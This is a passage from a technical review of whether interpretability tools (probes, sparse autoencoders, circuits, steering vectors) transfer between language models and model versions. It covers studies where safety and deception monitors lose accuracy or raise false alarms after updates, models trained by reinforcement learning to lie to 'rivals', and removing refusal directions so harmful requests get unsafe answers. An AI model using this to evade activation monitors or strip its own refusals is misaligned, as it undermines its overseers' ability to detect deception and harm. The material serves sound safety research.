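Cosine similarity can't match latents from different models, because their directions belong to different spaces. Researchers compare when the latents are active instead. *Towards Universality* (2024) ran a million tokens of text through Pythia and through Mamba, a language model that isn't a transformer. For each Pythia latent i, it reports the highest correlation with any Mamba latent j:

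ρᵢ = maxⱼ corr(activity of i, activity of j)

If two models each have a latent for French text, those latents should be active on the same tokens, even if their directions differ.

*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) also matches latents by correlation. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) say in *SharedSAE* that such matching finds partners for only a minority of latents and requires models with the same tokenizer. They avoid the matching step by training one dictionary on several models together.

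The results for different seeds make a low match rate hard to interpret. If only 40% of latents recur in a second dictionary for the same model, a match rate of 30% between two models may mostly reflect differences between the SAEs, and the models could be nearly identical. The fair baseline is the match rate between two dictionaries for one model under the same correlation rule. The table above doesn't provide it, because its percentages depend on cosine similarity.

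High correlations can also be misleading. Each Pythia latent has 24,576 candidate matches in a Mamba dictionary, so the best one may look good by chance. Some good matches are trivial. Heap and colleagues found latents for single words even in networks with random weights, and two such latents would correlate well because the same word activates both.

### Does the same circuit appear in another model?

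A circuit is a group of components that together perform a task. Many of these components are attention heads, the units in a transformer layer that select which earlier tokens to take information from.

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained small GPT-style models from scratch, with up to 50 seeds for each design. They compared attention heads by how much each token attended to every earlier token. This comparison needs no map between models because the models read the same tokens. For each head, they found the most similar head in the same layer of every other run and averaged the similarities. In a model with eight layers, the average fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth. In the deeper models, heads in the middle layers were the least consistent. Training with AdamW, which keeps weights small, made heads more consistent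 with almost no effect on model quality.

Whole residual streams were more consistent than heads, but Bali and colleagues measured the streams with CKA, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable. Different sets of heads could still plausibly produce similar activations.

Attention heads with similar attention patterns don't necessarily play the same role in different models. One well-known circuit in GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "Anna and Tom had lunch, and Tom gave the bill to" with "Anna". *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) looks for the same types of head as in this circuit in three models with about a billion active weights each. It concludes that the heads with the expected attention patterns aren't necessarily the ones that produce the answer.

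*Beyond Patching* (2026), the newest comparison across model families, groups tasks by how similar their circuits are. The groups were almost identical in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M. For example, both models had factual recall in one group and subject–verb agreement in another. But a set of nine heads proposed as common to many tasks had no significant effect on any task in Pythia. On tasks involving gendered pronouns, random sets of the same size did at least as well. Pythia may do this work in later layers, or the method may be too noisy there to detect it.

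Circuits also vary within one model, much as SAE latents do. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) ran an automatic circuit search three times under each of five input conditions. In three Pythia models, 60–82% of the connections common to all five conditions appeared in all three searches, compared with 1% of those specific to one condition. The common core kept 72–107% of the full circuit's probability for the correct answer. Comparing these cores between models therefore makes more sense than comparing full circuits, which contain many connections that another search wouldn't find.

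Comparing circuits between models also requires matching prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits found on one version of a task often fail on another version in the same model. Two research groups could therefore find different circuits in two models just because they worded the task differently.

### Information that models share but may not use

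Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, object that similar representations may have little to do with how models reach their answers. They tested 14 language models from eight families on 800 questions about mathematics, science, common misconceptions and everyday situations, and used two larger models for a further check. For each model, they trained a linear probe to predict from its activations whether it would answer correctly. They then applied the probe to a second model's activations to predict whether that model would answer correctly.

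The transferred probes were right 66% of the time. To test whether the models used this information, the researchers removed the probe's direction from a model's activations. This changed 1.5% of answers, and 5.5% in a larger test on questions that at least 10 of the 14 models had answered correctly. They conclude that the models share information about correctness but hardly use it.

If this holds for other properties, a detector could transfer between models while a steering vector for the same property had no effect. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) found a similar difference between detection and steering within one model.

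In that paper, a direction for how authoritative a source is, built from facts about states, also separated sources by authority almost perfectly for facts about countries (AUC of at least 0.995). But moving activations along that direction had almost no effect on which source the model relied on.

However, Usama and Chang's evidence is weaker than their conclusion. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9% of the time, so the transferred probes were only about three percentage points better. The paper also doesn't explain how a probe for one model can be applied to another model whose activations have a different length. The 1.5% figure comes from the five questions that all 14 models answered correctly. That is at most 70 answers, so 1.5% is about one changed answer.

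We might also expect a low rate from this kind of probe. It may detect that a question is easy, and a model can answer a question without representing it as easy. Removing one direction could also leave copies of the same information elsewhere in the activations. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about directions such as refusal, which researchers chose because they change behaviour.

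Usama and Chang also found that models were more alike on questions most of them failed (CKA of 0.897) than on questions most of them solved (0.830), although the reverse was true in mathematics. These scores are probably inflated, because the first group had only 201 questions and every model has at least 1,536 coordinates. With those sizes, even independent random numbers would score about 0.88. But neighbour overlap, which depends much less on the number of coordinates, was also higher on the questions most models failed (0.645 against 0.584).

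Untrained models were more alike than trained ones by both measures, with a neighbour overlap of 0.592 compared with 0.435. Some of the similarity between models must therefore come from their shared design and the input texts rather than from training.

The researchers expect tools for early layers to transfer better than tools for late ones, because CKA averaged 0.875 before the layer where a probe could first predict correctness and 0.274 after it. But the same paper also reports an average of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with that drop.

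A more direct test is to transfer a direction from one model to another and see whether it changes the second model's behaviour. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) did this with fitted maps between 11 models. The transferred refusal directions made the target models refuse harmless requests, while random directions had almost no effect. At least for refusal, then, the models share something that affects their behaviour.

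## Does a tool still work after its model is trained further?

Reusing a tool should be easiest when the target model is a further-trained version of the source model. Developers usually train a base model on a lot of text, then train it further to make a chat or reasoning model. Sweeney found that these further-trained models keep almost all their coordinates in place, so researchers can try an old probe or dictionary on them without fitting a map between the two models.

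### Probes for harmful requests

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models to detect harmful requests, then applied them unchanged to two successors of each, the developer's chat model and a distilled model. DeepSeek made the distilled models by training the base models on 800,000 examples prepared with its R1 reasoning model. The training prompts for the probes came from XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which safe and unsafe requests share alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?"

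These are the AUCs for the distilled models on kinds of prompt that the probes were not trained on. The last column is the angle between the base model's safety direction and the successor's. A model's safety direction is its average activation on unsafe prompts minus its average activation on safe ones.

| Base model | Old probe on base model | Old probe on successor | New probe on successor | Turn |
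|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 34.9° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 35.1° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 31.2° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 30.5° |

In the chat models, the direction turned by 17 to 34 degrees and the AUC changed by −0.006 to +0.027. The reused probe therefore lost almost no performance compared with the base model, though a new probe would have done slightly better in every case.

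Distillation also turned directions unrelated to safety. Tsatsos built 38 of these from labels such as whether a prompt begins with "How", and most turned by similar amounts. In the Olmo models, most of the turning seems to happen early in post-training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of 0.72 to 0.83 between probe directions in the base and post-trained models, but at least 0.998 between those in the later stages.

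### Why a 35-degree turn costs so little

Suppose the activations of safe and unsafe prompts in the successor form two round clouds. Each has a standard deviation of σ in every direction, and their centres are a distance D apart. A probe along the line between the centres sees a separation of D/σ. For a probe at an angle θ to that line, the centres are only D cos θ apart, but the spread is still σ because the clouds are round. The old probe therefore keeps this share of the separation:

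(D cos θ / σ) / (D / σ) = cos θ

The cosine of 35 degrees is about 0.82, so the old probe loses only 18% of the separation. If the scores in each class follow bell curves of equal width, we can convert a separation s into an AUC with

AUC = Φ(s / √2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The new probe for the distilled Llama model had an AUC of 0.930, which corresponds to a separation of 2.09. Keeping 82% of this leaves 1.71, or an AUC of about 0.89. The old probe's measured AUC was 0.897.

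This calculation assumes that the noise is equal in all directions. If the clouds are twice as wide along the direction the difference has turned toward as along the old one, the old probe keeps 94% of the separation the best linear probe could achieve. If they are half as wide there, it keeps only 58%. In the distilled models, the old probes actually kept 88% to 98%, a little more than the cosine predicts. In the chat models, the measured share was sometimes above the cosine and sometimes below. The cosine is a useful rough guide, but we still need to test the probe on the successor.

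### The ranking survives but the alarm may not

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested whether alarm thresholds also keep working after an update. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts and then replaced the model. Switching from the base version of Mistral-7B to its chat version raised false alarms from 1.01% to 15.12%, while the AUC fell by only 0.0058. Switching between two versions of the chat model instead lowered the share of harmful prompts caught from 74% to 37%, again with almost no change in AUC.

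Shifting every score by the same amount can have this effect. In a bell curve, the 1% threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above the average. If an update raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations, the threshold is only 1.03 above the new average, and about 15% of harmless prompts exceed it. The AUC stays the same because the order of the scores hasn't changed. In the real updates, the spread of the scores often changed as well.

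Resetting the threshold takes little work. Shire and Kim ran stored harmless prompts through the new model and chose a new threshold, which brought false alarms back to about 1% in all nine cases they tested. A new threshold doesn't restore detection if the classes have moved closer together. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) reports that after brief fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B, a new threshold raised a probe's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each class) from 0.602 to only 0.713.

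Thresholds also failed to transfer between datasets. Tsatsos chose a threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts, but it caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in another dataset, OR-Bench. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's harmless but alarming-sounding prompts, even on the base models they came from. On the distilled models, they flagged 38% to 68%, so a probe that still works after an update may also raise more false alarms.

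### When probes go stale

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found much larger losses. After LoRA fine-tuning, 43% to 54% of the probes lost at least 0.05 AUC, and about one in seven fell below 0.70. Quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory, caused a loss of at least 0.05 in at most about 3% of cases. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), training Qwen2.5-7B on just 256 examples of refusal also lowered its probes' performance by 8.1 points, while quantization alone had no comparable effect.

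Whether a probe still works after further training also depends on the property it detects. Across all of Duan's updates, 57% of probes for personal information had large losses, compared with 36% of those for harmful requests and only 8% of those that separate unsafe requests from safe ones that sound unsafe. Some of the fine-tuning taught the models to rewrite text containing personal information, which may have changed the activations that the personal-information probes read.

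Duan and Tsatsos probably disagree partly because their methods differ. Duan read only the last token of each prompt, at six fixed layers. Tsatsos averaged over the last eight tokens and used the layer where safe and unsafe prompts were easiest to separate. Shire and Kim also averaged over tokens and chose the best layer. When they applied Duan's criteria to their own LoRA fine-tunes, no probe at that layer counted as stale on average.

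Where Duan's probes failed, retrained probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC, so most of the information had survived. A map fitted without labels also repaired the old probes. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports the same kind of repair for probes whose performance had fallen almost to chance within 1,500 steps of further training.

### Sparse autoencoders from base to chat models

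A dictionary can still work after its model is trained further, even though we might expect it to be more fragile than a probe because it has to reconstruct the whole activation. In 2024 researchers trained SAEs on base models and used them in the matching chat models. Tsatsos reports that a dictionary from base Mistral-7B preserved 98.85% of the chat model's performance at predicting text, compared with 99.01% for one trained on the chat model itself.

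This is the same lenient measure on which GPT-4's dictionary scored 98.2%. The gap was clearer in explained variance, which was 61% for the base dictionary and 69% for the chat dictionary. These figures also exclude the few unusually large activations, which the base dictionary could not reconstruct. A little extra training on chat activations largely fixed this. Transfer failed completely in the first version of Gemma 2B, where chat training had changed the weights more than usual.

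In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on six newer models at three depths. Unexplained variance rose by about 5% when they switched from web text to conversations, and by another 2–3% when they switched from the base model to the chat model. Most of the loss therefore came from the new kind of text. *DLM-Scope* (2026) extends the result to a diffusion language model, which fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right. The base dictionary worked there except at the deepest layer.

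The same dictionary can work in both models even though different latents are active. Galichin and colleagues looked at the tokens on which the two models' activations differed most, about 13% to 17% of all tokens. On these tokens, only 10% to 50% of the latents active in either model were active in both.

They then studied refusal in Gemma-2-2B. They picked the 64 latents in the base model's dictionary that responded most to harmful requests in the chat model, and combined them to approximate the chat model's refusal direction. Removing this combination cut the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%. When they instead picked the latents by their activity in the base model, about 70% of the responses stayed safe. Only five latents were in both sets. A latent's label written for the base model may therefore be out of date in the chat model, even if the dictionary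 reconstructs the chat model's activations well.

Laubrock (2026) also found in *Represented but misread* that further training can change how a model uses information it already had. Probes separated true from false negated statements almost perfectly in every model tested, but several base models answered questions about these statements badly, while their post-trained versions did much better.

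Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers instead of giving it examples to copy, also seems to change which latents are active more than it changes how well the dictionary works. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), the share of variance that a fixed dictionary left unexplained rose only from 52.1% to 53.9% during training, while the overlap with the originally active latents fell to about 72%. The drift was largest in the last layers.

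### Natural language autoencoders on fine-tuned models

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues left open whether a natural language autoencoder works on other versions of its model. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested this with the published autoencoders for four chat models. They applied each autoencoder to 20 fine-tunes of its model, each trained to conceal a different secret word. These are the average changes in explained variance compared with the original model:

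| Model | Neutral prompts | Prompts related to the secret |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.091 | +0.101 |
| Gemma 3 12B | +0.045 | −0.019 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +0.048 | −0.045 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.075 | −0.309 |

The autoencoders mostly still worked after this light fine-tuning, except on Llama. Fine-tuning had shifted Llama's activations the most, and its autoencoder also lost more accuracy than the others for a shift of the same size. Heavier training did more damage, and the Qwen autoencoder was unusable on Qwen2.5-Coder, which had been trained on more than 5.5 trillion additional tokens, mostly code.

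The researchers also used the secret words to test the autoencoder's descriptions. They subtracted the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's on the same neutral prompt and had the autoencoder describe the difference. For most of the fine-tunes, some descriptions included the secret word. However, a few common words, especially "book", also appeared in descriptions of fine-tunes with other secrets.

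### Truth probes in models that learn to deceive

*The Truth Was Never Gone* cites an experiment by Taufeeque and colleagues in which reinforcement learning lowered the average AUC of deception probes in four models to 0.376 outside the probes' original domain. The training had not targeted the probes. The probes may never have measured truth, so a score below 0.5 is not necessarily a sign that a model has learned to hide it.

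*The Truth Was Never Gone* demonstrates this with a game. The prompt gives the model a secret value, 0 or 1. The model should report it truthfully to an ally and give the opposite value to a rival:

| Who asks | True answer | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

The two labels are identical in conversations with allies, so a probe trained and tested only on those conversations could be detecting either property. In conversations with rivals the labels are opposite, so the probe's AUCs for the two properties must add up to 1.

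Gemma-2-9B was trained with reinforcement learning until it lied to rivals every time. A probe trained only on examples involving allies was then tested on examples involving rivals. At the last layer, its AUC was 0.006 for the truth, and so 0.994 for the false answer the model was trained to give. A probe trained on examples of both kinds scored 1.000 on the same activations, so they still contained the truth in a form a probe could read. However, the second probe had about twice as much training data, and it needed labelled examples of the model lying, which developers may not have if they haven't already caught it doing so.

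The probe might also have read a leftover copy of the value in the prompt. In a harder version of the game, a Gemma model instructed to lie to rivals had to work out the value by comparing two numbers. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation stayed at chance up to layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, which suggests that it was reading a result the model had computed. But this model lied to rivals only part of the time, and reinforcement learning never made a model lie reliably in this version. There is also no good evidence that the model uses the probe's direction. In the Gemma model that always lied in the simpler game, adding the direction to the activations made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful.

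Training a new probe doesn't always help. With one wording of the instructions to lie, a new probe trained on Llama-3.1-8B's conversations with allies had an AUC of 0.080 for identifying the truth in conversations with rivals. An old probe, trained under different wording, scored 0.986 on the same conversations. Both probes had scored perfectly on conversations with allies. A new probe did help in a Gemma model. When researchers moved the old probe from the simple game to the harder one, its AUC fell to 0.282, while a new probe reached 1.000.

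Not all losses after reinforcement learning come from this ambiguity. Tsatsos tried some models trained from their base by reinforcement learning alone, but their activations had barely changed (cosine similarity of at least 0.9998), so they were a weak test of whether old probes still work. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, followed a model that changed more. Their probe read which task a prompt had assigned to a given name. During reinforcement learning on code, its accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714, and retraining the probe raised it only to 0.792. About half of the loss therefore came from a probe that no longer fitted the model, and the rest from information that had become harder to read linearly.

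## How is a direction carried from one model to another?

Because separately trained models don't share coordinates, researchers need a map between their activations to use one model's direction in another.

### Fitting a map

We run the same text through both models and save the activations at one layer of each. If the models share a tokenizer, every token gives a pair, hₛ from the source model and hₜ from the target model. We then find the matrix M and the list of constants m that minimise the average, over all pairs, of

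‖M hₛ + m − hₜ‖²

A matrix plus a constant is an affine map. The matrix need not be square, so the two models can have different widths.

Suppose the source model represents sentiment s and formality f as (s, f), and the target model represents them as (f + 1, 2s, 0). The fit gives a constant (1, 0, 0) and a matrix that turns (s, f) into (f, 2s, 0). This matrix turns the sentiment steering vector (1, 0) into (0, 2, 0). We leave out the constant because a steering vector is the difference between two activations, so the constant cancels in the subtraction.

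To carry a probe, we map the other way, from the target's activations to the source's coordinates, and apply the old probe there. In this example, the activation (x, y, z) becomes (y/2, x − 1), so the sentiment probe (1, 0) gives y/2. A probe with weights (0, 0.5, 0) gives the same result when applied directly to the target's activations.

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, propose that such a map exists between any two models with the same tokenizer and training data, because each model's representations are a different projection of one larger, shared feature space. As support, they fitted a linear map between the dictionary directions of two Gemma Scope SAEs and judged the error small. However, they paired latents by index number, which is arbitrary in separately trained dictionaries. Their error of 114 is also about what unrelated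 directions would give. With 16,384 directions of length 1, the error would be 128 without any fit, and fitting 3,584 unrelated coordinates would lower it to about 113 by chance. The fit is therefore weaker evidence than tests of what the maps can do.

### Joining two models

Model stitching means running the early layers of one model, mapping the activations, and finishing in the later layers of another. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, did this with a smaller model A and a larger model B from the same family. They trained a map up from A to B and a map down from B to A together:

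loss = ‖up(hA) − hB‖² + ‖down(hB) − hA‖² + ‖down(up(hA)) − hA‖² + ‖up(down(hB)) − hB‖²

The first two terms make each map accurate, and the last two make each map undo the other. For a chosen layer of A, they used the layer of B whose activations correlated with it best. They then measured how well the stitched models predicted web text. These are the next-token losses, where lower is better:

| Models A and B | A alone | B alone | Start in A, finish in B | Start in B, finish in A | B, mapped down and back up |
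|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 | 3.29 |
| GPT-2 Small and Medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 | 2.81 |
| Gemma-2-2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 | 2.66 |

GPT-2 Small joined to GPT-2 Medium predicts about as well as GPT-2 Small alone. Gemma-2-9B typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 11, but only about 1 in 27 when its input comes from Gemma-2-2B. Chen and colleagues describe the results overall as close to those of the original models, which seems generous for pairs other than GPT-2 Small and Medium.

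The test in the last column uses none of A's layers. Its results look best, but they show only that a space with as few dimensions as A's can hold most of what B's later layers use.

### Carrying a whole dictionary

A sparse autoencoder can move between models too. We map B's activation down into A's coordinates, apply A's SAE, and map the reconstruction back up. Write the maps as up(h) = M h + m and down(h) = N h + n, and A's SAE as z = σ(E h + a) and ĥ = D z + b. The three steps then combine into a new SAE for B:

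z = σ(E N h + E n + a)

ĥ = M D z + M b + m

The new encoder matrix is E N, so the down map N converts each latent's reading vector. The new decoder matrix is M D, so the up map M converts each latent's writing direction. Each latent keeps its index, so researchers can reuse the old labels as first guesses.

The transferred SAEs were better than random ones but clearly worse than SAEs trained on B. The table compares the unexplained variance of the transferred SAEs in B with that of the original SAEs in A. It also compares how much each model's next-token loss rises when the model runs on the SAEs' reconstructions.

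| Models | Unexplained variance in A | Unexplained variance in B | Rise in loss in A | Rise in loss in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 2.16 |
| GPT-2 | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.96 |
| Gemma-2 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.85 |

Chen and colleagues partly attribute this to a limit on the rank of the new matrices, the number of independent directions they contain. Vectors in Gemma-2-2B have 2,304 coordinates, and those in Gemma-2-9B have 3,584. The transferred directions all come from the smaller model, so they span at most 2,304 dimensions of the larger space, however many latents there are. For example, if the up map turns (x, y) into (x, y, 0), no combination of latents can rebuild the third coordinate of (2, 1, 5). The encoder has the same limit, since the down map discards at least 1,280 dimensions.

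The rank limit probably explains only a small part of the increase in loss. Mapping GPT-2 Medium's activations down and back up has the same limit, but it raised the loss by 0.04, compared with 0.96 for the transferred SAE. In Gemma, the increases were 0.30 and 0.85, respectively. A more likely cause of the rest is that activations mapped down from B differ from those that A's SAE learned to reconstruct.

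A transferred SAE is more useful as a starting point for further training. In Pythia-160M, SAEs that started this way reached about 90% explained variance with 30–50% less computation than SAEs that started from random values. This figure includes the computation for the map, about 1% of a full SAE training run, but not for the smaller model's SAE, which took more than half as much computation as one for the larger model. The method therefore saves computation only if researchers already have the smaller model's SAE or want it anyway. It is also not worthwhile for SAEs with small dictionaries, which take little computation to train from scratch.

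### Probes and steering vectors

Chen and colleagues trained probes on Pythia-70M for eight yes-or-no classification tasks, then mapped Pythia-160M's activations into Pythia-70M's activation space and applied the probes there. Without retraining, probes on the full activations were about as accurate as probes trained on Pythia-160M itself. Probes on a few transferred latents beat probes on random latents in most tasks but did poorly on tasks about code and language. Retraining them on the same latents brought them almost level with Pythia-160M's own probes, so the latents still held the relevant information.

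For steering, Chen and colleagues used the two Gemma models and 20 European languages. Each vector was the difference of means between text in one language and English text. They steered with it on 163 prompts that didn't ask for any particular language. These are the percentages of answers in the intended language:

| Language | 2B, native vector | 2B, vector from 9B | 9B, native vector | 9B, vector from 2B |
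|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81 | 79 | 85 | 83 |
| Spanish | 74 | 69 | 80 | 69 |
| Swedish | 69 | 48 | 79 | 31 |
| Greek | 85 | 48 | 87 | 4 |
| Hungarian | 72 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| French | 83 | 77 | 9 | 69 |
| Average of all 20 | 54 | 29 | 32 | 22 |

German and Spanish carried well both ways, but Hungarian failed to carry from 9B to 2B even though the native vector worked. Languages more common in web text, which the map was also trained on, tended to carry better.

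The results for the 2B model are easier to interpret because every native vector had some effect. In the 9B model, the native vectors for nine languages worked at most 9% of the time. The French vector from the 2B model did far better than the native one, which suggests a problem with the native vector. Chen and colleagues cap recovery at 100%, so French counts as a complete success even though the native vector had hardly any effect to recover.

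Vectors for other instructions, such as writing in capital letters, generally transferred less well between the chat versions of these models. The probes and steering vectors also came from different model families, so these experiments don't show that probes are easier to transfer in general.

Bello and colleagues carried steering vectors from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B for a range of multiple-choice tasks. For each question, they measured how strongly the 9B model preferred one answer, first with its own vector and then with the carried one. The two sets of preferences were highly correlated on most tasks. This is weaker evidence of transfer than it seems, because the 9B model already prefers some answers to others without steering, so the correlation would be perfect even at a steering strength of zero. To test transfer, we would need to compare how much each vector changed the preferences.

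### Which details survive?

Chen and colleagues also tested which latents keep their function after transfer. They asked a language model to rewrite sentences, keeping the grammar and punctuation but replacing the content with something unrelated. For example, "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". A latent for the last comma in a list is active on both sentences, while a latent for food is active only on the first. They called a latent structural if it was active on all versions of a sentence and semantic otherwise.

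Each latent's activity was multiplied by its direct effect on the score of the actual next token, and the results were then correlated between the two models. In GPT-2, structural latents usually had fairly high correlations. Semantic latents were more divided, with many transferring very well and many hardly at all.

Chen and colleagues mention two possible reasons. One is that larger models use their extra dimensions for narrower meanings, which a smaller model doesn't represent. The other is that structural latents tend to be active more often and account for more of the variance, so fitting the map by squared error favours them. If the second is right, a different map might carry more of the semantic latents between the same models.

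The categories are also imprecise. A latent for the word "But" counts as structural if every rewritten sentence keeps that word. A latent that keeps its function can still gain another one. In GPT-2 Small, one latent reduced the activity of certain attention heads. After transfer to GPT-2 Medium, it reduced the activity of one head but increased the activity of another.

### Maps from output vectors

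Lee and colleagues' method, Emb2Emb, uses the models' output matrices, which hold one vector per token, and needs no activations from text. If two models share a tokenizer, these vectors already come in matching pairs. Lee and colleagues fitted a linear map from one model's output vectors to the other's using 100,000 tokens, then used the map to carry steering vectors.

Researchers carried steering vectors for seven behaviours, including sycophancy and survival instinct, from the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3 to the 8B version. In most cases, changing the steering strength had a similar effect with the carried vector as with the 8B model's own (native) vector. Carried vectors also reduced toxic text in GPT-2 models about as well as native ones in most cases.

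Their explanation is that a steering vector often points towards the output vectors of related words. The residual stream passes part of the steering vector on to the last layer, where it raises those words' scores. For example, one vector they carried from Llama 3 8B to the 3B version was for preferring immediate rewards. Its nearest tokens in the 3B model included "simpler" and "immediate", while a reversed vector from a later layer was close to "waiting".

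Like the logit lens, this route probably works less well in early layers. It also depends on the two models arranging their output vectors similarly. The Gemma 2 models don't, and the experiments didn't include them.

### Curved maps and several layers

In 2025 Oozeer and colleagues carried steering vectors between models mainly by using a nonlinear autoencoder as the map. This is a small network trained to convert one model's activations into another's. Bello and colleagues report that Oozeer's group had mixed or negative results with affine maps. They also note that Oozeer's group trained its maps on the same data it used to derive the steering vectors, so the two groups' results aren't directly comparable.

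All these methods pair one source layer with one target layer, but a computation that takes one layer in one model may take several in another. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets each target layer draw on all the source layers. For example, target layer 10 might use 20% of source layer 7, 50% of layer 8 and 30% of layer 9. A small network computes these weights separately for each prompt. A second step, the same for every layer, converts the mixture into the target model's coordinates.

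They trained maps in both directions between seven models from three families, with 1 to 8 billion weights. They used only the last token of each prompt, so the models didn't need the same tokenizer. The table compares their method with a version that pairs single layers at the same relative depth. A match is correct if the mapped activation is closer to the target model's activation for the same prompt than to its activation for any other test prompt.

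| Measure | Similar sizes | Larger to smaller | Smaller to larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct matches, one layer | 72.7% | 75.7% | 68.6% |
| Correct matches, several layers | 83.3% | 84.7% | 80.8% |
| Probe AUC, one layer | 0.646 | 0.654 | 0.664 |
| Probe AUC, several layers | 0.683 | 0.658 | 0.693 |

The probes detect false answers to trivia questions. Using several layers improved matching in every group but improved the probes much less. The gain from larger to smaller models is within the variation between training runs, and an AUC of 0.69 is also too low for a reliable detector.

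The gains in matching were largest between model families, where simple linear maps may work at only a few depths. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) reports that such maps between Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct worked only near the top of the residual stream. That experiment used the target model's output stage to produce answers from the mapped activations, which is harder than matching prompts and may favour late layers.

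Maps can also carry directions between vision-language models with different architectures. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) describes maps fitted on 3,000 ordinary photographs without emotion labels. These maps made emotion vectors work across pairs that included Ministral-3, even when the vectors came from text. The mapped vectors changed the receiving model's behaviour, although some had only modest cosine similarity to that model's own emotion vectors. Mapping didn't help every pair. Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 were chosen as a pair whose emotion vectors already corresponded without a map.

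### From 1.7 billion weights to 235 billion

Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, carried a direction from Qwen3-1.7B to three larger Qwen3 models. The direction makes a model check its reasoning less often. To build it, Vitenko took 35 points in one solution where the small model was about to write "Wait" or a similar word. A natural language autoencoder described the activation at each point, and Vitenko edited the descriptions to predict that the solution would continue instead of predicting doubt. The direction is the average change in the reconstructed activations.

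Vitenko fitted each affine map on about 46,700 pairs of activations, taken about 70% of the way through both models. During steering, the larger model received the carried direction at paragraph breaks in its reasoning. These are the results on 400 mathematics questions, along with the change in accuracy on 128 harder competition problems:

| Model | Tokens saved | Change in accuracy (points) | Change on competition problems (points) |
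|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B (source) | 30.2% | −2.1 | −7.0 |
| 8B | 31.9% | −0.1 | −3.2 |
| 30B | 30.2% | −0.6 | −5.4 |
| 235B | 35.1% | −0.8 | −5.6 |

The savings are similar partly because Vitenko chose each larger model's steering strength to match the small model's saving as closely as possible on separate questions, while keeping accuracy within set limits. Still, random directions sent through the same maps made the answers longer. Without steering, the larger models already solved at least 97.8% of the 400 questions, so the competition problems are a better test of whether steering harms their reasoning.

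Vitenko computed a simpler direction separately in the 1.7B and 8B models by subtracting average activations before "Wait" from average activations before ordinary paragraphs. In the 8B model, its own direction saved 26.7% of tokens, and the direction carried over from the 1.7B model saved 22.0%, recovering about 82% of that saving.

The autoencoder transferred less well. To describe a larger model's activation, Vitenko mapped it down, had the 1.7B verbaliser write a description, rebuilt an activation from the text, and mapped that back up. The reconstructed activations explained 0.334 of the variance in the 8B model and 0.386 in the 30B model, compared with 0.632 when the autoencoder worked on its own model. Mapping the activations down and back up without text gave 0.584 and 0.686, so most of the loss came from the text step.

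The descriptions also contained little that was specific to the larger models. Vitenko had the verbaliser describe the 1.7B model's own activations on the same text, then mapped the reconstructions to the larger models. These reconstructions explained 0.318 and 0.374 of the variance in the larger models' activations, almost as much as before. In another test, both models read the same reasoning but differed in how likely they were to express doubt next. Differences between the descriptions correlated only weakly with this difference, with rank correlations of 0.07 to 0.19. Projecting the mapped activations onto the steering direction, without using the descriptions, gave correlations of 0.38 for the 8B model and 0.17 for the 30B model.

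## When does a carried direction fail?

Published tests of carried directions have produced conflicting results, even with similar linear maps. The results differ partly because researchers compare the carried direction with different things and use different text to fit the map.

### Comparison with random directions

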